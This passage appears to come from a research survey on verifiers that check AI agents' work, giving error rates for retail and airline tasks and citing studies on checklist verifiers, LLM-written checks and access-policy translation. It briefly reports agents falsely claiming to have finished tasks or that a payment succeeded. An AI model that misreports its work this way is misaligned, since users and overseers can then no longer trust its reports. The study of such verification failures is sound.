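| Retail | 83 of 137 (61%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Airline | 25 of 41 (61%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The retail verifier made both kinds of error. It accepted 130 outcomes, of which 54 (42%) were wrong, though in six of the 54 the agent had not claimed to have finished. The airline figures come from only 58 cases.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives examples of both errors from a verifier that works through a checklist. The verifier accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered a $192 fare difference, but the booking system refused the payment because the balance was too low. In another case, it blocked a customer who had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because it required exact wording that the policy didn't.

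Verifiers written by language models can be too strict for a similar reason. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 that had wrongly rejected valid solutions. Eight had never fully accepted a valid solution in their own tests. The other eight had, but their tests used only the kind of solution that the faulty check allowed. The 16 were chosen because they had failed, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that it would help to test a specification on correct answers its author didn't write.

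When both versions of a policy are formal, a program can measure how far they differ. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) warns that small translation errors can give people too much access without anyone noticing. Its tool has a language model write a simpler version of an access rule, then counts the cases in which the two versions agree. If they don't agree closely enough, the tool keeps the original. For high-risk reviews, the paper recommends requiring exact agreement within the range checked. If the original policy exists only in prose, people have to judge the disagreements themselves.
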